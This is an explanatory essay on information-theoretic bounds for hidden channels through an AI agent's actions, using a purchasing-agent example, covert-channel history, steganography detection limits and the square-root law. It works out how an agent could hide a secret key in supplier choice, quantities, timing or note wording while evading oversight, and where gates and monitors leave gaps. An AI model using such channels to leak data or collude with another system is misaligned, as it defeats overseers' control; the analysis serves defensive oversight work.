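# Information-theoretic bounds on hidden channels through an agent's action space

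## What a hidden channel through actions is and how its size is measured

A hidden channel is a way of passing information that a system's designers did not intend for communication. The idea comes from computer security, where it is called a covert channel. A program that is not allowed to send a file to an outsider can still do things the outsider notices, such as filling a disk or finishing late. If the two have agreed on what each event means, the outsider can read a message from them. An AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, has many more such choices, including which tool to call, what number to enter, when to act and how to word a note. Any of these choices can convey information to another AI system without the agent's overseers intending it.

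Overseers can search for a hidden message, or they can limit how much information any message could carry. They can set a limit without knowing how the message is encoded, but they need a unit to measure it in. That unit comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Ordinary access control, the rules on which program may open which file, can stop the program from writing into the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. But the owner must still receive a bill. If the program computes the bill, it can hide data in the amount, so that a charge of 10.02 means one thing and 10.03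 another. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

To close the billing channel completely, the customer has to calculate the bill and leave the owner only the right to refuse the job, much as companies do with purchase orders. Another of Lampson's examples is harder to close. The program varies how much it computes and how often it reads the disk, and a second program on the same machine detects the change in speed. Other users' activity adds noise, but a suitable code can still send the message reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero. The system could force the program to run at a pace the customer sets, by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads. That may be inefficient, and for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested the less wasteful option of bounding the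 channel's capacity.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, carries the bill over to AI agents. Suppose the customer cannot inspect or take over the billing program, and can check only that the amount looks roughly plausible. The one guarantee left is that the owner learns at most the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. AI agents fit this description because they learn their behaviour, and nobody has a complete specification of it to check. (Whether a few leaked bits also mean little harm is a separate matter, and Schroeder de Witt argues that they need not.)

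Suppose an AI agent (the sender) replaces the billing program, a second AI system (the receiver) replaces the owner, and any action the receiver can observe replaces the bill. The sender's action space is the set of actions it can take at one step, including their parameters, wording and timing. The receiver may have a legitimate reason to see those actions, as the owner did to see the bill.

### Storage and timing channels

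Lampson used "covert" only for channels not meant to carry information, such as the load on the system, and counted the bill as a "legitimate" channel. The US Defense Department's later criteria for trusted computers call a channel covert if it lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, which can include the bill. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) points out that the same flow of information can therefore be covert under one policy and authorized under another. Whether an agent's choice of supplier is a hidden channel likewise depends on what its overseers have allowed it to communicate.

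In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver later reads. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from UNIX, which refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. A program with access to secrets puts a file into a directory or takes it out. A program without that access then tries to delete the directory and learns one bit from whether the deletion succeeds.

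In a timing channel, the sender signals by changing when something happens. For example, two programs that share a processor can agree on moments at which the sender either runs or stays idle, and the receiver can tell which because it cannot run at the same time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish timing channels from storage channels by what reaches the receiver. In a storage channel, the responses differ but all take the same time. In a timing channel, the response is always the same but the time it takes varies, and in a mixed channel both vary. Most agents' actions form mixed channels, since an order or an email has both content and a sending time.

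### From the secret to the guess

The path of a hidden message has the same shape in all these cases:

secret S → action X → filter → observation Y → guess Ŝ

The sender knows S and chooses the action X based on it. A filter is any step between sender and receiver that changes, delays or replaces the action, such as a rule that rounds amounts or a queue that releases messages on the hour. The receiver sees the result, Y, and guesses S. A table giving the probability of each observation for each action describes the filter completely. Overseers can often work out or measure that table, but they cannot know the code that turns S into X, so their measures assume the sender uses the best possible code.

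Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random choice, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

If an agent has two possible actions and uses them equally often, the entropy is 1 bit. If it takes the first action nine times in ten, that action carries 0.15 bits of surprise and the other carries 3.32, so the entropy, which is their average weighted by frequency, is 0.47 bits. An agent that always does the same thing has zero entropy and cannot signal anything.

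High entropy alone does not show a leak, because an action can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the secret. Mutual information corrects for this. It is the number of bits that observing one variable reveals, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the receiver has seen the observation. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, gives an example with two actions. A machine holds a single bit, which the sender either flips or leaves alone. The receiver then looks at the bit, but a third user may have flipped it as well. Suppose the third user does so at random one time in ten. If the sender flips half the time, the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about what the sender did and ends with 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the sender flips only one time in ten, the mutual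 information falls to 0.21 bits.

Capacity is the largest mutual information that a sender can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all the frequencies p(x) with which the sender might use its actions

The sender cannot control the noise, as Moskowitz and Kang point out, but it can choose how often to use each action. In Millen's machine the best choice is to use each of the two actions half the time, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits per action. By Shannon's theory, a good enough code can get as close to this rate as the sender likes with almost no errors, but no code can reliably exceed it. A message of 1,000 bits would therefore need roughly 1,900 actions.

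If the third user of the same machine flips the bit exactly half the time, the capacity is zero and no code can get a message through. But if the receiver can see, predict or control what the third user does, it can undo the flips, and the capacity returns to a full bit.

### When one guess is enough

Mutual information is an average, so it can understate a serious leak. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two small programs whose secret is a random 64-bit number. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks slightly less by mutual information, 8.17 bits against 9. Yet someone who sees its output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 2⁵⁵ for the second program.

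Smith therefore proposed measuring leaks by the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Min-capacity is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise this chance. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) uses that name. Issa, Wagner and Kamath arrive at the same quantity from a different definition in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) and call it maximal leakage.

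It is easy to calculate. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, write the channel as a table with a row for each input and a column for each observation, take the largest entry in each column, and add these up. The sum is the factor:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ max p(y|x), with the maximum over x and the sum over y

Their proof starts with π(x), the probability of input x before any observation. The best guess succeeds with probability max π(x) before an observation and Σ_y max_x p(y|x)π(x) after one. Replacing every π(x) in the sum with max π(x) cannot decrease it, and dividing by max π(x) then leaves the sum of the column maxima. When all inputs are equally likely, the replacement changes nothing, so the bound is exact.

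In the flipping example, the two column maxima are 0.9 and 0.9. Their sum, 1.8, is the factor by which the receiver's chance of guessing correctly rises, from 0.5 to 0.9. The min-capacity is therefore log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with an ordinary capacity of 0.53 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that min-capacity is always at least as large as ordinary capacity. The two are equal when there is no noise, so two actions that the receiver can always tell apart give 1 bit on either measure.

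The two values differ because capacity counts only what the receiver can reconstruct reliably, while min-capacity counts any improvement in a guess. Capacity therefore suits a sender and receiver who cooperate over many actions, and min-capacity suits a short secret and a single observation. Min-capacity limits the factor by which the chance of a correct guess can grow, not the chance itself. If an outsider has a one in a million chance of guessing a password, one observation of this channel raises that chance to at most 1.8 in a million.

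### Why no later step can add information

A fact called the data-processing inequality makes these numbers useful to someone who places a filter between two agents. If each step in the chain depends only on the step before it, then

I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X), and also I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C

This inequality means that no later step can add information about the secret. The filter works from the action alone and the receiver works from the observation alone, so neither can recover information that an earlier step has lost. This holds however clever the receiver is. It also holds for any code the two agents may have agreed on, because capacity already assumes the best one. Issa and colleagues show that the same inequality holds for maximal leakage, so the argument works for either measure.

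Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the inequality to a filter between a language model and its tools. The filter checks what kind of access each tool call requires, such as reading a file, and refuses the call if that kind is not on a declared list. Writing π for the filter and Y for the model's output, Metere gets I(world; π(Y)) ≤ I(world; Y). Engineers don't need to understand the model to use this bound. It depends on the filter, which they can inspect, and it holds even if the model is trying to leak information.

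The inequality's weak point is its assumption that information reaches the receiver only through the filter. Suppose a filter rounds the time of each order to the hour, but the receiver can also read a log with the original times. A bound on the filtered orders does not cover what the receiver learns from the log. The inequality also fails if the filter uses the secret. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and a capacity figure covers only the paths someone has listed.

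### Bits per action and bits per second

Much of the older literature on covert channels uses "bandwidth" to mean capacity in bits per second. The National Computer Security Center does the same, while admitting that it is "an abuse of terminology". Strictly, bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a continuous signal occupies, measured in hertz. Moskowitz and Kang object to using one word for both, because the capacity of such a signal depends on its power P and the noise N as well as its bandwidth W: C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

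If every action takes the same time, converting is simple division. A channel of 0.53 bits per action, used once every ten seconds, carries 0.053 bits per second. If some actions take longer than others, the sender has to weigh information against time, and Moskowitz and Kang give the capacity per unit of time as

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the average duration of an action. Suppose there is no noise, one action takes one second and the other takes two. Using them equally often sends 1 bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.667 bits per second. Using the quick one about 62% of the time sends only 0.96 bits per action, but the average action is now shorter and the rate rises to 0.694.

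A channel's capacity can depend far more on the speed of the actions than on the choice between them. The National Computer Security Center calculates the capacities of two storage channels in Secure Xenix, a UNIX-like system, each with two signals. One signals whether a system table of files is full, and has a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. The other, the directory channel described above, has a capacity of only 0.512 bits per second, mainly because a failed attempt to delete a directory took about three seconds on that machine.

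How much the receiver learns also depends on how often it looks. In Millen's account, a receiver that looks too often mostly finds that the sender has not acted yet, while one that looks very rarely may learn a lot per look but almost nothing per second.

### A purchasing agent

A company's AI agent buys its supplies, placing one order an hour. For each order, the agent picks one of 8 suppliers. Four of them are equally good, and the other four cost a fixed amount more. The agent also picks one of 256 quantities, chooses which of the 60 minutes in the hour to send the order, and writes a short note to go with it.

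The agent, which is the sender, has read confidential company files. The receiver is a second AI system that sees every order as part of its own work but is not supposed to learn what is in those files. The supplier, the quantity and the note can act as a storage channel, and the minute the order is placed can act as a timing channel. The company can put a filter between the two systems to round the quantity, hold the order back or rewrite the note. Task loss is the damage that the agent or the filter does to the agent's legitimate work. For example, the agent might buy from an expensive supplier only to send a signal, or the filter might round an order up to more than the company needs.

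## How many bits a limited set of actions can carry

If the receiver on a hidden channel can tell k actions apart, one action carries at most log₂ k bits, whatever code the sender uses. This is the simplest limit on such a channel, and engineers can often find k by reading the definitions of an agent's tools.

### Why the limit is log₂ k

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also equals the uncertainty about the observation minus the part that would remain if the receiver already knew the action:

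I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k

The first inequality holds because H(Y|X) cannot be negative. The second holds because k possible observations have the most entropy when they are all equally likely, and then each carries log₂ k bits of surprise. Both steps hold for any code. Without noise, the sender reaches the limit by producing each of the k observations equally often. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) applies the same argument to a computer program with a secret input, and so measures the program's capacity by counting its possible outputs.

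The k in this formula is the number of different observations the receiver can make, which may be much smaller than the number of actions. An agent with 1,000 tools can send at most 1 bit per call to a receiver that sees only whether the call succeeded.

The same count limits min-capacity. Each entry in a channel's table is at most 1, so the maxima of its k columns add up to at most k. One observation can therefore multiply the receiver's chance of guessing a secret by at most k.

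The actual leak can be far below the limit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check, which has two outcomes and so a capacity of 1 bit. If the password is a random 64-bit string, a single guess is almost certainly wrong, and the result leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. To leak a full bit, the check would have to succeed half the time. An agent that is trying to signal can choose how often it takes each action, so the limit is a more realistic estimate for it than for a password check.

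### Combining several choices

Most actions involve more than one choice. If the agent can combine its choices freely, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. Shannon gave this as one reason for measuring information with logarithms, since two punched cards ought to hold twice as much as one. For the purchasing agent, the count is as follows:

| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 8 | 3 |
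| Quantity | 256 | 8 |
| Minute of the hour | 60 | 5.9 |
| All three together | 122,880 | 16.9 |

A 128-bit encryption key therefore fits in 8 orders, which the agent places in one working day, even without using the note. The count includes orders that make no business sense, so an agent that must also do its job well can send less information.

The bits for supplier and quantity no longer add if some combinations do not exist. If one of the eight suppliers sold in only two quantities, 1,794 combinations would remain instead of 2,048, and they would carry 10.8 bits instead of 11.

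At one order an hour, 16.9 bits per order is only 0.0047 bits per second. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that the US Defense Department's criteria treated 100 bits per second as a high rate because many computer terminals ran at that speed. He asks how long a 512-bit key would stay secret at even one bit per second, which works out to about eight and a half minutes. The purchasing agent is about 200 times slower, but it could still send the key in 31 orders.

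Order can carry information too. An agent that can do m different tasks in any order has m! sequences to choose from, so its choice can carry log₂ m! bits, or 6.9 bits for five tasks and 21.8 for ten. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, describes an agent that sends a record with tool, priority and decision fields. Software that reads the record ignores the order of the fields, but the six possible orders can carry 2.6 bits. Tailor's protocol accepts a record only in one fixed form, which removes these bits and any hidden in alternative names for the same tool. If the rules still permit M different plans, though, the choice of plan can carry about log₂ M bits.

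An agent can also signal through the number of actions it takes. If it may act up to N times, the total has N + 1 possible values, including zero, so the total alone can carry log₂(N + 1) bits.

In practice, some of these channels work much better than others. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on AI agents that browse the web. A test website offered an agent four references and asked it to respond in a way that would reveal which one matched what it was looking for. With four equally likely answers, the response can carry at most 2 bits. When the agent opened the matching reference, the website's operator identified it correctly in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. When the agent had to signal through the order of its requests, the figure was 67.9%, because agents often reorder requests or send several at once. If the errors fell evenly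 on the three wrong answers, these accuracies would correspond to about 1.57 and 0.59 bits. The agents had not agreed on a code with the website, so a cooperating sender might do better.

### Many actions

A sequence of T actions, each chosen from k options, carries at most T log₂ k bits, even if the agent bases each choice on everything that has happened so far. Tailor proves more generally that if each turn reveals at most b bits beyond what earlier turns revealed, the whole exchange reveals at most the sum of these per-turn limits.

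A small limit on what each action can leak therefore does little to limit the total leak unless something also limits the number of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an example in CaMeL, a system that protects agents by tracking where their data comes from. Each run of an agent's program reveals whether CaMeL's security policy blocked it, which is at most one bit. But a loop outside the protected part of the system can restart the program after each failure, so an attacker could extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

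### The option of doing nothing

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. In Metere's view, a defence should aim to make the channel's capacity too low to send a key or a customer record at a useful rate.

Being able to skip an order gives the purchasing agent one more option than the 122,880 it already has, which adds about 0.00001 bits. Skipping matters more once the company has removed the other options. If the supplier, quantity, minute and note were all fixed and the agent could decide only whether to order, it could still send 1 bit an hour, or a 128-bit key in five days and eight hours.

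The company could remove this last bit by requiring an order every hour, but then a timer could replace the agent. More generally, the capacity is zero only if the receiver could predict every action from what it already knows. An agent is useful because it responds to things that others have not yet taken into account, so a useful agent almost always has some capacity left.

### Rules about what may follow what

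Some rules allow every action but limit which actions may follow each other. Shannon's example was the telegraph, where one space could not directly follow another. Calculating the capacity under such a rule starts with a graph that has a point for each action and an arrow from each action to every action that may come next. A table A represents this graph, with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 elsewhere.

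Multiplying A by itself counts the allowed sequences. If the agent can get from any action to any other, the number of allowed sequences of n actions grows roughly as λⁿ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. (An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of numbers, multiplied by the table, comes back λ times as large.) If all actions take the same time, the capacity is

C = log₂ λ bits per action

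Suppose the purchasing agent may not use the same supplier twice in a row. It then has 8 options for the first order and 7 for each later one. Every row of the table contains seven 1s, so multiplying the table by a list of eight 1s gives eight 7s, and λ is 7. The capacity of the supplier choice falls from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. A whole order still carries 16.7 bits, and the 128-bit key still fits in 8 orders.

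Suppose the company instead forbids two orders in a row from the four expensive suppliers. After a cheap supplier the agent has 8 options, and after an expensive one it has 4. The largest eigenvalue is 4 × 1.618, or 6.47, which gives 2.69 bits per order. Two of these bits come from choosing among four suppliers of the same kind, and the other 0.69 comes from choosing between cheap and expensive. The 0.69 matches the earlier example of actions that take one or two seconds, because an expensive order forces a cheap one after it and so takes up two places in the sequence. To reach this capacity, the agent would place about 28% of its orders with expensive suppliers.

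Some agent systems already contain such a graph. *Trident* (2026), a framework for protecting agents from malicious instructions in the data they read, writes its security policies as finite automata, which are graphs whose arrows are permitted tool calls. A policy can limit the total number of calls as well as their order. When the total is limited, there is no long-run rate to calculate, and engineers can count the permitted sequences for the whole task. In one of *Trident*'s examples, the agent may make one payment of up to $5,000 to one of three vendors. If it can choose any amount in whole cents, or not pay at all, it has about 1.5 million options, so its choice can carry up to 20.5 bits even though the cap limits how much money the company can lose.

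### Noise from other users

All these counts assume that nothing disturbs the signal. Millen's two-state machine, in which any user can flip a single bit, shows how much capacity noise removes. Between two looks by the receiver, each user may flip the bit many times, but only the parity of the flips matters, that is, whether their number is odd or even. Let X be the parity of the sender's flips and V the parity of everyone else's. The change that the receiver sees is

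Y = X + V (mod 2)

For someone who knows X, the only uncertainty left in Y is the uncertainty in V. The mutual information is therefore H(Y) − H(V). The first term is at most 1 bit, and the sender reaches that by making X odd half the time. Millen thus obtains

C = 1 − H(V)

A choice between two actions can carry at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and random flips of that bit reduce the capacity by the entropy of the flips. The capacity falls as more users add noise. If each user independently flips the bit one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits with one user, 0.20 with three and 0.008 with ten.

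The noise limits the channel only while the receiver cannot know or control it. Millen compares capacity with non-interference, a stricter security standard under which deleting all the sender's inputs must never change what the receiver sees. He proves that a system that meets this standard has zero capacity if the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. A system with zero capacity can still fail the standard, as the two-state machine does when the noise is perfectly random. Millen calls the standard pessimistic because it rests on the implicit assumption that the receiver may know or control the other users' inputs.

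Counting actions is pessimistic in the same way, which is reasonable for a group of AI agents. Overseers would have to be sure that none of the other agents is helping the receiver before treating those agents' activity as noise.

### A gate between the model and its tools

Engineers can limit a leak by installing a gate that keeps the number of possible actions small. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a deterministic interface with at most K outputs passes at most log₂ K bits. The paper adds that a small set of outputs does not by itself prevent a leak. In its test task, an agent sends each incident report to one of 16 destinations, so each choice can carry up to 4 bits.

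Metere applies the rule to the filter that admits a tool call only if it needs a declared kind of access. With |D| declared kinds, the filter has |D| + 1 possible outputs, because a refusal is also an output. Each call then leaks at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. With ten kinds of access, the limit is 3.5 bits per call, or 27.7 bits over eight calls.

This figure covers only the kind of access. The gate Metere describes passes on each admitted call in full, including its arguments. In the paper's worked example, a skill is allowed to fetch web pages from any address under example.com. If the agent can choose the address, it can send 94 bits in 20 lower-case letters to anyone who reads the web server's logs. The limit of log₂(|D| + 1) bits is correct for a receiver that sees only which kind of call took place, but the arguments must also be counted if the receiver can see them. Metere also leaves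 timing and ordinary messages to other safeguards.

*Trident* also counts values as well as kinds of call, but for information flowing the other way, from untrusted text to the planning model. The planning model never reads this text directly. A second model processes it and returns answers to the planner's queries, and a deterministic monitor counts each answer against a budget of bits. The number of bits depends only on how many answers were possible, so a yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit and a choice among three vendors uses about 1.58. A separate budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, and the models' randomness and the user's decisions stay fixed, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible behaviour. *Trident* includes a proof of this bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

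Under attack, the system completed 54% to 74% of tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. The budgets never ran out in those runs, so the figures do not show how a tight budget would affect task completion. A similar meter could count what an agent sends out against a budget, provided each output came from a finite list.

### Free text and code

Many outputs do not come from a short list. Garby and colleagues consider a fixed set of n permitted values suitable for yes-or-no answers and labels, but not for account numbers or free text. Similarly, *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against earlier harmless runs, keeps lists of known values for recipients, accounts and product identifiers, but not for message bodies or web addresses, because those change with every call. *Trident* hides free text from its planner instead of counting it, but the hidden text can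 still become the body of an email.

We can calculate how many bits text can carry, but the limit, though correct, is too high to be useful. Text made from 64 different characters can carry up to 6 bits per character, so a 200-character note with an order could carry 1,200 bits, about 70 times as much as the rest of the order. That is enough for the agent to send nine 128-bit keys at once. Code has the same problem. If a file contains 20 functions that can appear in any sequence, the sequence alone can carry 61 bits.

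Most strings of 200 characters are nonsense, and an overseer would notice them. Counting only the sensible notes would lower the limit, but nobody can list them all. A note with a fixed meaning can still be worded in many ways. If it has 20 places where either of two phrases would do, it can carry 20 bits, which is more than the supplier, the quantity and the minute combined.

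## What the sender can signal while doing its task well and going unnoticed

A sender that has to perform well and go unnoticed can signal less than the counts so far suggest, even with no filter between it and the receiver. Those counts assume that the sender can use any action as often as it likes. But a purchasing agent that sent half its orders to expensive suppliers would be bad at its job, and its overseers would probably notice.

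### Capacity under a cap on task loss

Let d(x) be the task loss of action x compared with the best action available. If the average loss may not exceed D, the capacity becomes

C(D) = max I(X;Y), taken over all frequencies p(x) with Σ p(x)d(x) ≤ D

When the receiver sees every action without noise, the mutual information is simply the entropy H(X). The sender then needs the frequencies that have the largest entropy within the cap. These fall exponentially as the loss rises:

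p(x) = 2^(−βd(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ 2^(−βd(x))

The number β sets how strongly the sender avoids costly actions. At β = 0 it uses all actions equally often, and as β grows it keeps more and more to the best ones. To see that nothing does better, take any other frequencies q(x) within the cap:

H(q) ≤ Σ q(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) = log₂ Z + β Σ q(x)d(x) ≤ log₂ Z + βD

The first step holds because average surprise is smallest for someone who expects the true frequencies. If the sender sets β so that its average loss is exactly D, p has entropy log₂ Z + βD, and no q has higher entropy.

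For the purchasing agent's choice of supplier, the formula gives the four cheap suppliers one frequency and the four expensive ones another, lower one. If the agent sends a fraction e of its orders to expensive suppliers, it can signal

2 + h(e) bits per order, where h(e) is the entropy of the choice between cheap and expensive

Even with e = 0, the agent can signal 2 bits per order at no loss, because the four best suppliers are tied.

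| Orders sent to expensive suppliers | Bits per order | Extra bits for each expensive order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | – |
| 1% | 2.08 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 2.29 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 2.47 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.0 |

The first deviations add the most bits each. A single expensive order among 100 could be in any of 100 places, so its position can carry 6.6 bits. When half the orders are already expensive, one more barely changes how much the sender can signal. The slope of h(e) is log₂ ((1 − e)/e), which is infinite at e = 0 and falls to zero at e = 1/2.

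The same thing happens with order quantities. Suppose the receiver knows how many units the company needs, and the loss is proportional to how far an order misses that number. If orders may miss by one unit on average, the quantity can carry 2.54 bits. If they may miss by only a tenth of a unit on average, the loss is a tenth as large, but the quantity can still carry 0.58 bits, almost a quarter as much.

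A strict cap on task loss may leave most of a channel's capacity intact. If the agent may cause no loss at all and only one quantity is right, it loses all 8 bits in the quantity and 1 of the 3 bits in the choice of supplier. It keeps the other 2 supplier bits, the 20 bits in the wording of its note and, if nobody minds when the order arrives, the 5.9 bits in the choice of minute. That leaves 27.9 bits per order, enough to send a 128-bit key in five orders without any loss on the task.

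### Tasks with many steps

In many tasks, an action affects which choices the agent has later. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, study a sender that has to earn reward in such a process while a receiver tries to work out a message from its states and actions.

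They begin with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy ignores the message and maximizes

E[Σ R(S,A) + α H(A|S)]

Here R is the reward, H(A|S) is the entropy of the action for someone who knows the state, and the temperature α sets how much reward the agent will give up for more entropy. For a single step, this gives the same exponential weights as before. For several steps, an action's weight also depends on the later rewards and entropy it makes possible.

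Sokota and colleagues prove that the sender can use the message to make choices that the policy would otherwise make at random. Averaged over all messages, the sender takes each action in each state exactly as often as the policy would, so its average reward does not change. It can send at most as many bits this way as the total entropy of its actions.

In one test of the method, the sender must cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one within eight moves, and every route that arrives in time earns the same reward. There are at least 316 such routes, so the choice of route can carry 8.3 bits without reducing the reward. With 128 possible messages (7 bits), the method was optimal or nearly optimal at both crossing the grid and conveying the message. A sender trained by ordinary trial and error, paired with an ideal receiver, conveyed its message only slightly more than half the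 time.

The method also works for much longer messages. The sender transmitted a 16 × 16 black-and-white image (256 bits) while balancing a pole on a moving cart, and a 22 × 22 image (484 bits) while playing Pong. At suitable temperatures, it made no errors and still got the highest possible score. When the environment replaced 5% of the actions with random ones, the pole stayed up but the image had a few errors. With the same noise in Pong, the image arrived intact, but the sender won only about 80% of its games.

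Agents do not necessarily find such codes by themselves. Sokota and colleagues describe a game with two equally likely messages and three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0 points. A sender that always takes the best action earns 4 points, and one that uses one of the two best actions for each message earns 3.5 on average. If a correct guess by the receiver is worth more than 1 point, signalling earns more in total. But a sender that has already learned to always take the best action gives the receiver nothing to learn from. The receiver then ignores the sender's actions, so the sender has no reason to start signalling.

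In a larger system, the acting agent may not know the message. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends the method to an agent that receives only a compressed, rate-limited signal from another party. By the data-processing inequality, the agent's actions can then carry no more information about the message than this signal does.

### How many bits coordination takes

Two agents may need far fewer bits to coordinate what they do than to exchange a message. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, consider a first agent whose actions X depend on outside circumstances, and a second agent whose actions Y should depend on X in some chosen way, p(y|x). They prove that over a long sequence the first agent has to send at least

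R = I(X;Y) bits per action

and that any higher rate is enough.

For example, suppose the first agent draws one of k tasks at random, and the second agent must choose a different one. The first agent would need log₂ k bits to name its task, but log₂ (k/(k − 1)) bits are enough to help the second agent avoid it. With eight suppliers, that is 0.19 bits instead of 3. The purchasing agent could therefore keep another buyer away from its own supplier with less than the 0.29 extra bits it gains by sending 5% of its orders to expensive suppliers.

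Some coordination requires no communication. If outside circumstances do not fix either agent's action, both can feed the same time stamp into a random number generator and follow any joint plan they agreed on earlier. A capacity limit therefore restricts only coordination that depends on something one agent knows and the other does not.

Cuff and colleagues also distinguish two standards of coordination. The weaker one requires only that combinations of the agents' actions occur with the right frequencies over time. The stronger one requires that a statistician be unable to tell the whole sequence from random draws, which matters when an opponent is looking for patterns.

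### A measure of how detectable signalling is

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Its standard example is a prison where two inmates may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden knows the distribution P of innocent letters and has to decide whether a letter came from P or from Q, the distribution that signalling produces. Cachin measures the difference by the relative entropy, or divergence:

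D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if its divergence is at most ε.

This number limits every possible test, because no processing of the observations can increase the divergence. If overseers never raise a false alarm, they miss the signalling with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies the measure to AI agents whose overseers do allow some false alarms:

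detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A divergence of 0.005 nats keeps the detection rate within 5 percentage points of the false-alarm rate. If the overseers see only a random quarter of the messages, Ghanem's bound for partial observation lowers the margin to 2.5 points.

Suppose an innocent purchasing agent never uses an expensive supplier, while a signalling agent uses it for 5% of orders. The divergence is log₂ (1/0.95), or 0.074 bits per order. The chance that the signalling agent has not used the expensive supplier after n orders is 0.95ⁿ, which is exactly Cachin's limit of 2^(−0.074n). This chance falls to 10% after 45 orders. The rare deviations that harm task performance least per bit can therefore expose the sender.

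### The square-root law

The sender has more room if innocent behaviour already varies at random. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*, analyse a sender that slips extra packets into other people's network traffic, and their argument works equally well for orders. Suppose many agents order through one system at random, independent times, and overseers cannot tell who placed which order. They expect N orders over some period, and the sender adds m more on average, also at random times. The total number is then all that helps the overseers decide, and the divergence is

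D = m − N ln(1 + m/N) ≤ m²/(2N) nats

The sender can keep the divergence below δ by adding at most √(2δN) orders. With δ = 0.005, it can hide 10 extra orders among 10,000, or 100 among a million. The square root appears because the total varies by about √N even when the sender adds nothing, which is 100 orders when N is 10,000. If the sender adds many times √N orders, overseers can catch it by raising an alarm whenever the total is too far above N.

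The number of hidden bits follows the same rule as long as each extra order carries a limited number of them, even if that limit is large. If the overseers count orders without reading them, 10 extra orders at 16.9 bits each can carry a 128-bit key.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, prove the law for a broad class of noisy channels. They fix a limit δ on the divergence of a whole sequence of n actions. The divergence of the sequence is at least n times that of the average action, so the average action can have a divergence of at most δ/n. If a small share γ of the actions are signals, the divergence per action is proportional to γ². The share therefore cannot exceed a multiple of 1/√n, and n actions contain at most a multiple of √n signals. A hundred times as many actions allow only about ten times as many hidden bits.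 (They take the divergence of Q from P instead of P from Q. For small differences this hardly matters, but it becomes infinite if the sender ever does something that never happens innocently.)

A longer shared secret does not let the sender exceed the limit. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves this for radio signals in random background noise. If the number of bits the sender tries to transmit grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the overseer is almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

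The number of bits per action therefore falls towards zero, so the capacity in the usual sense is zero, but the total number of bits has no upper limit. Someone who reports only bits per action could miss this leak.

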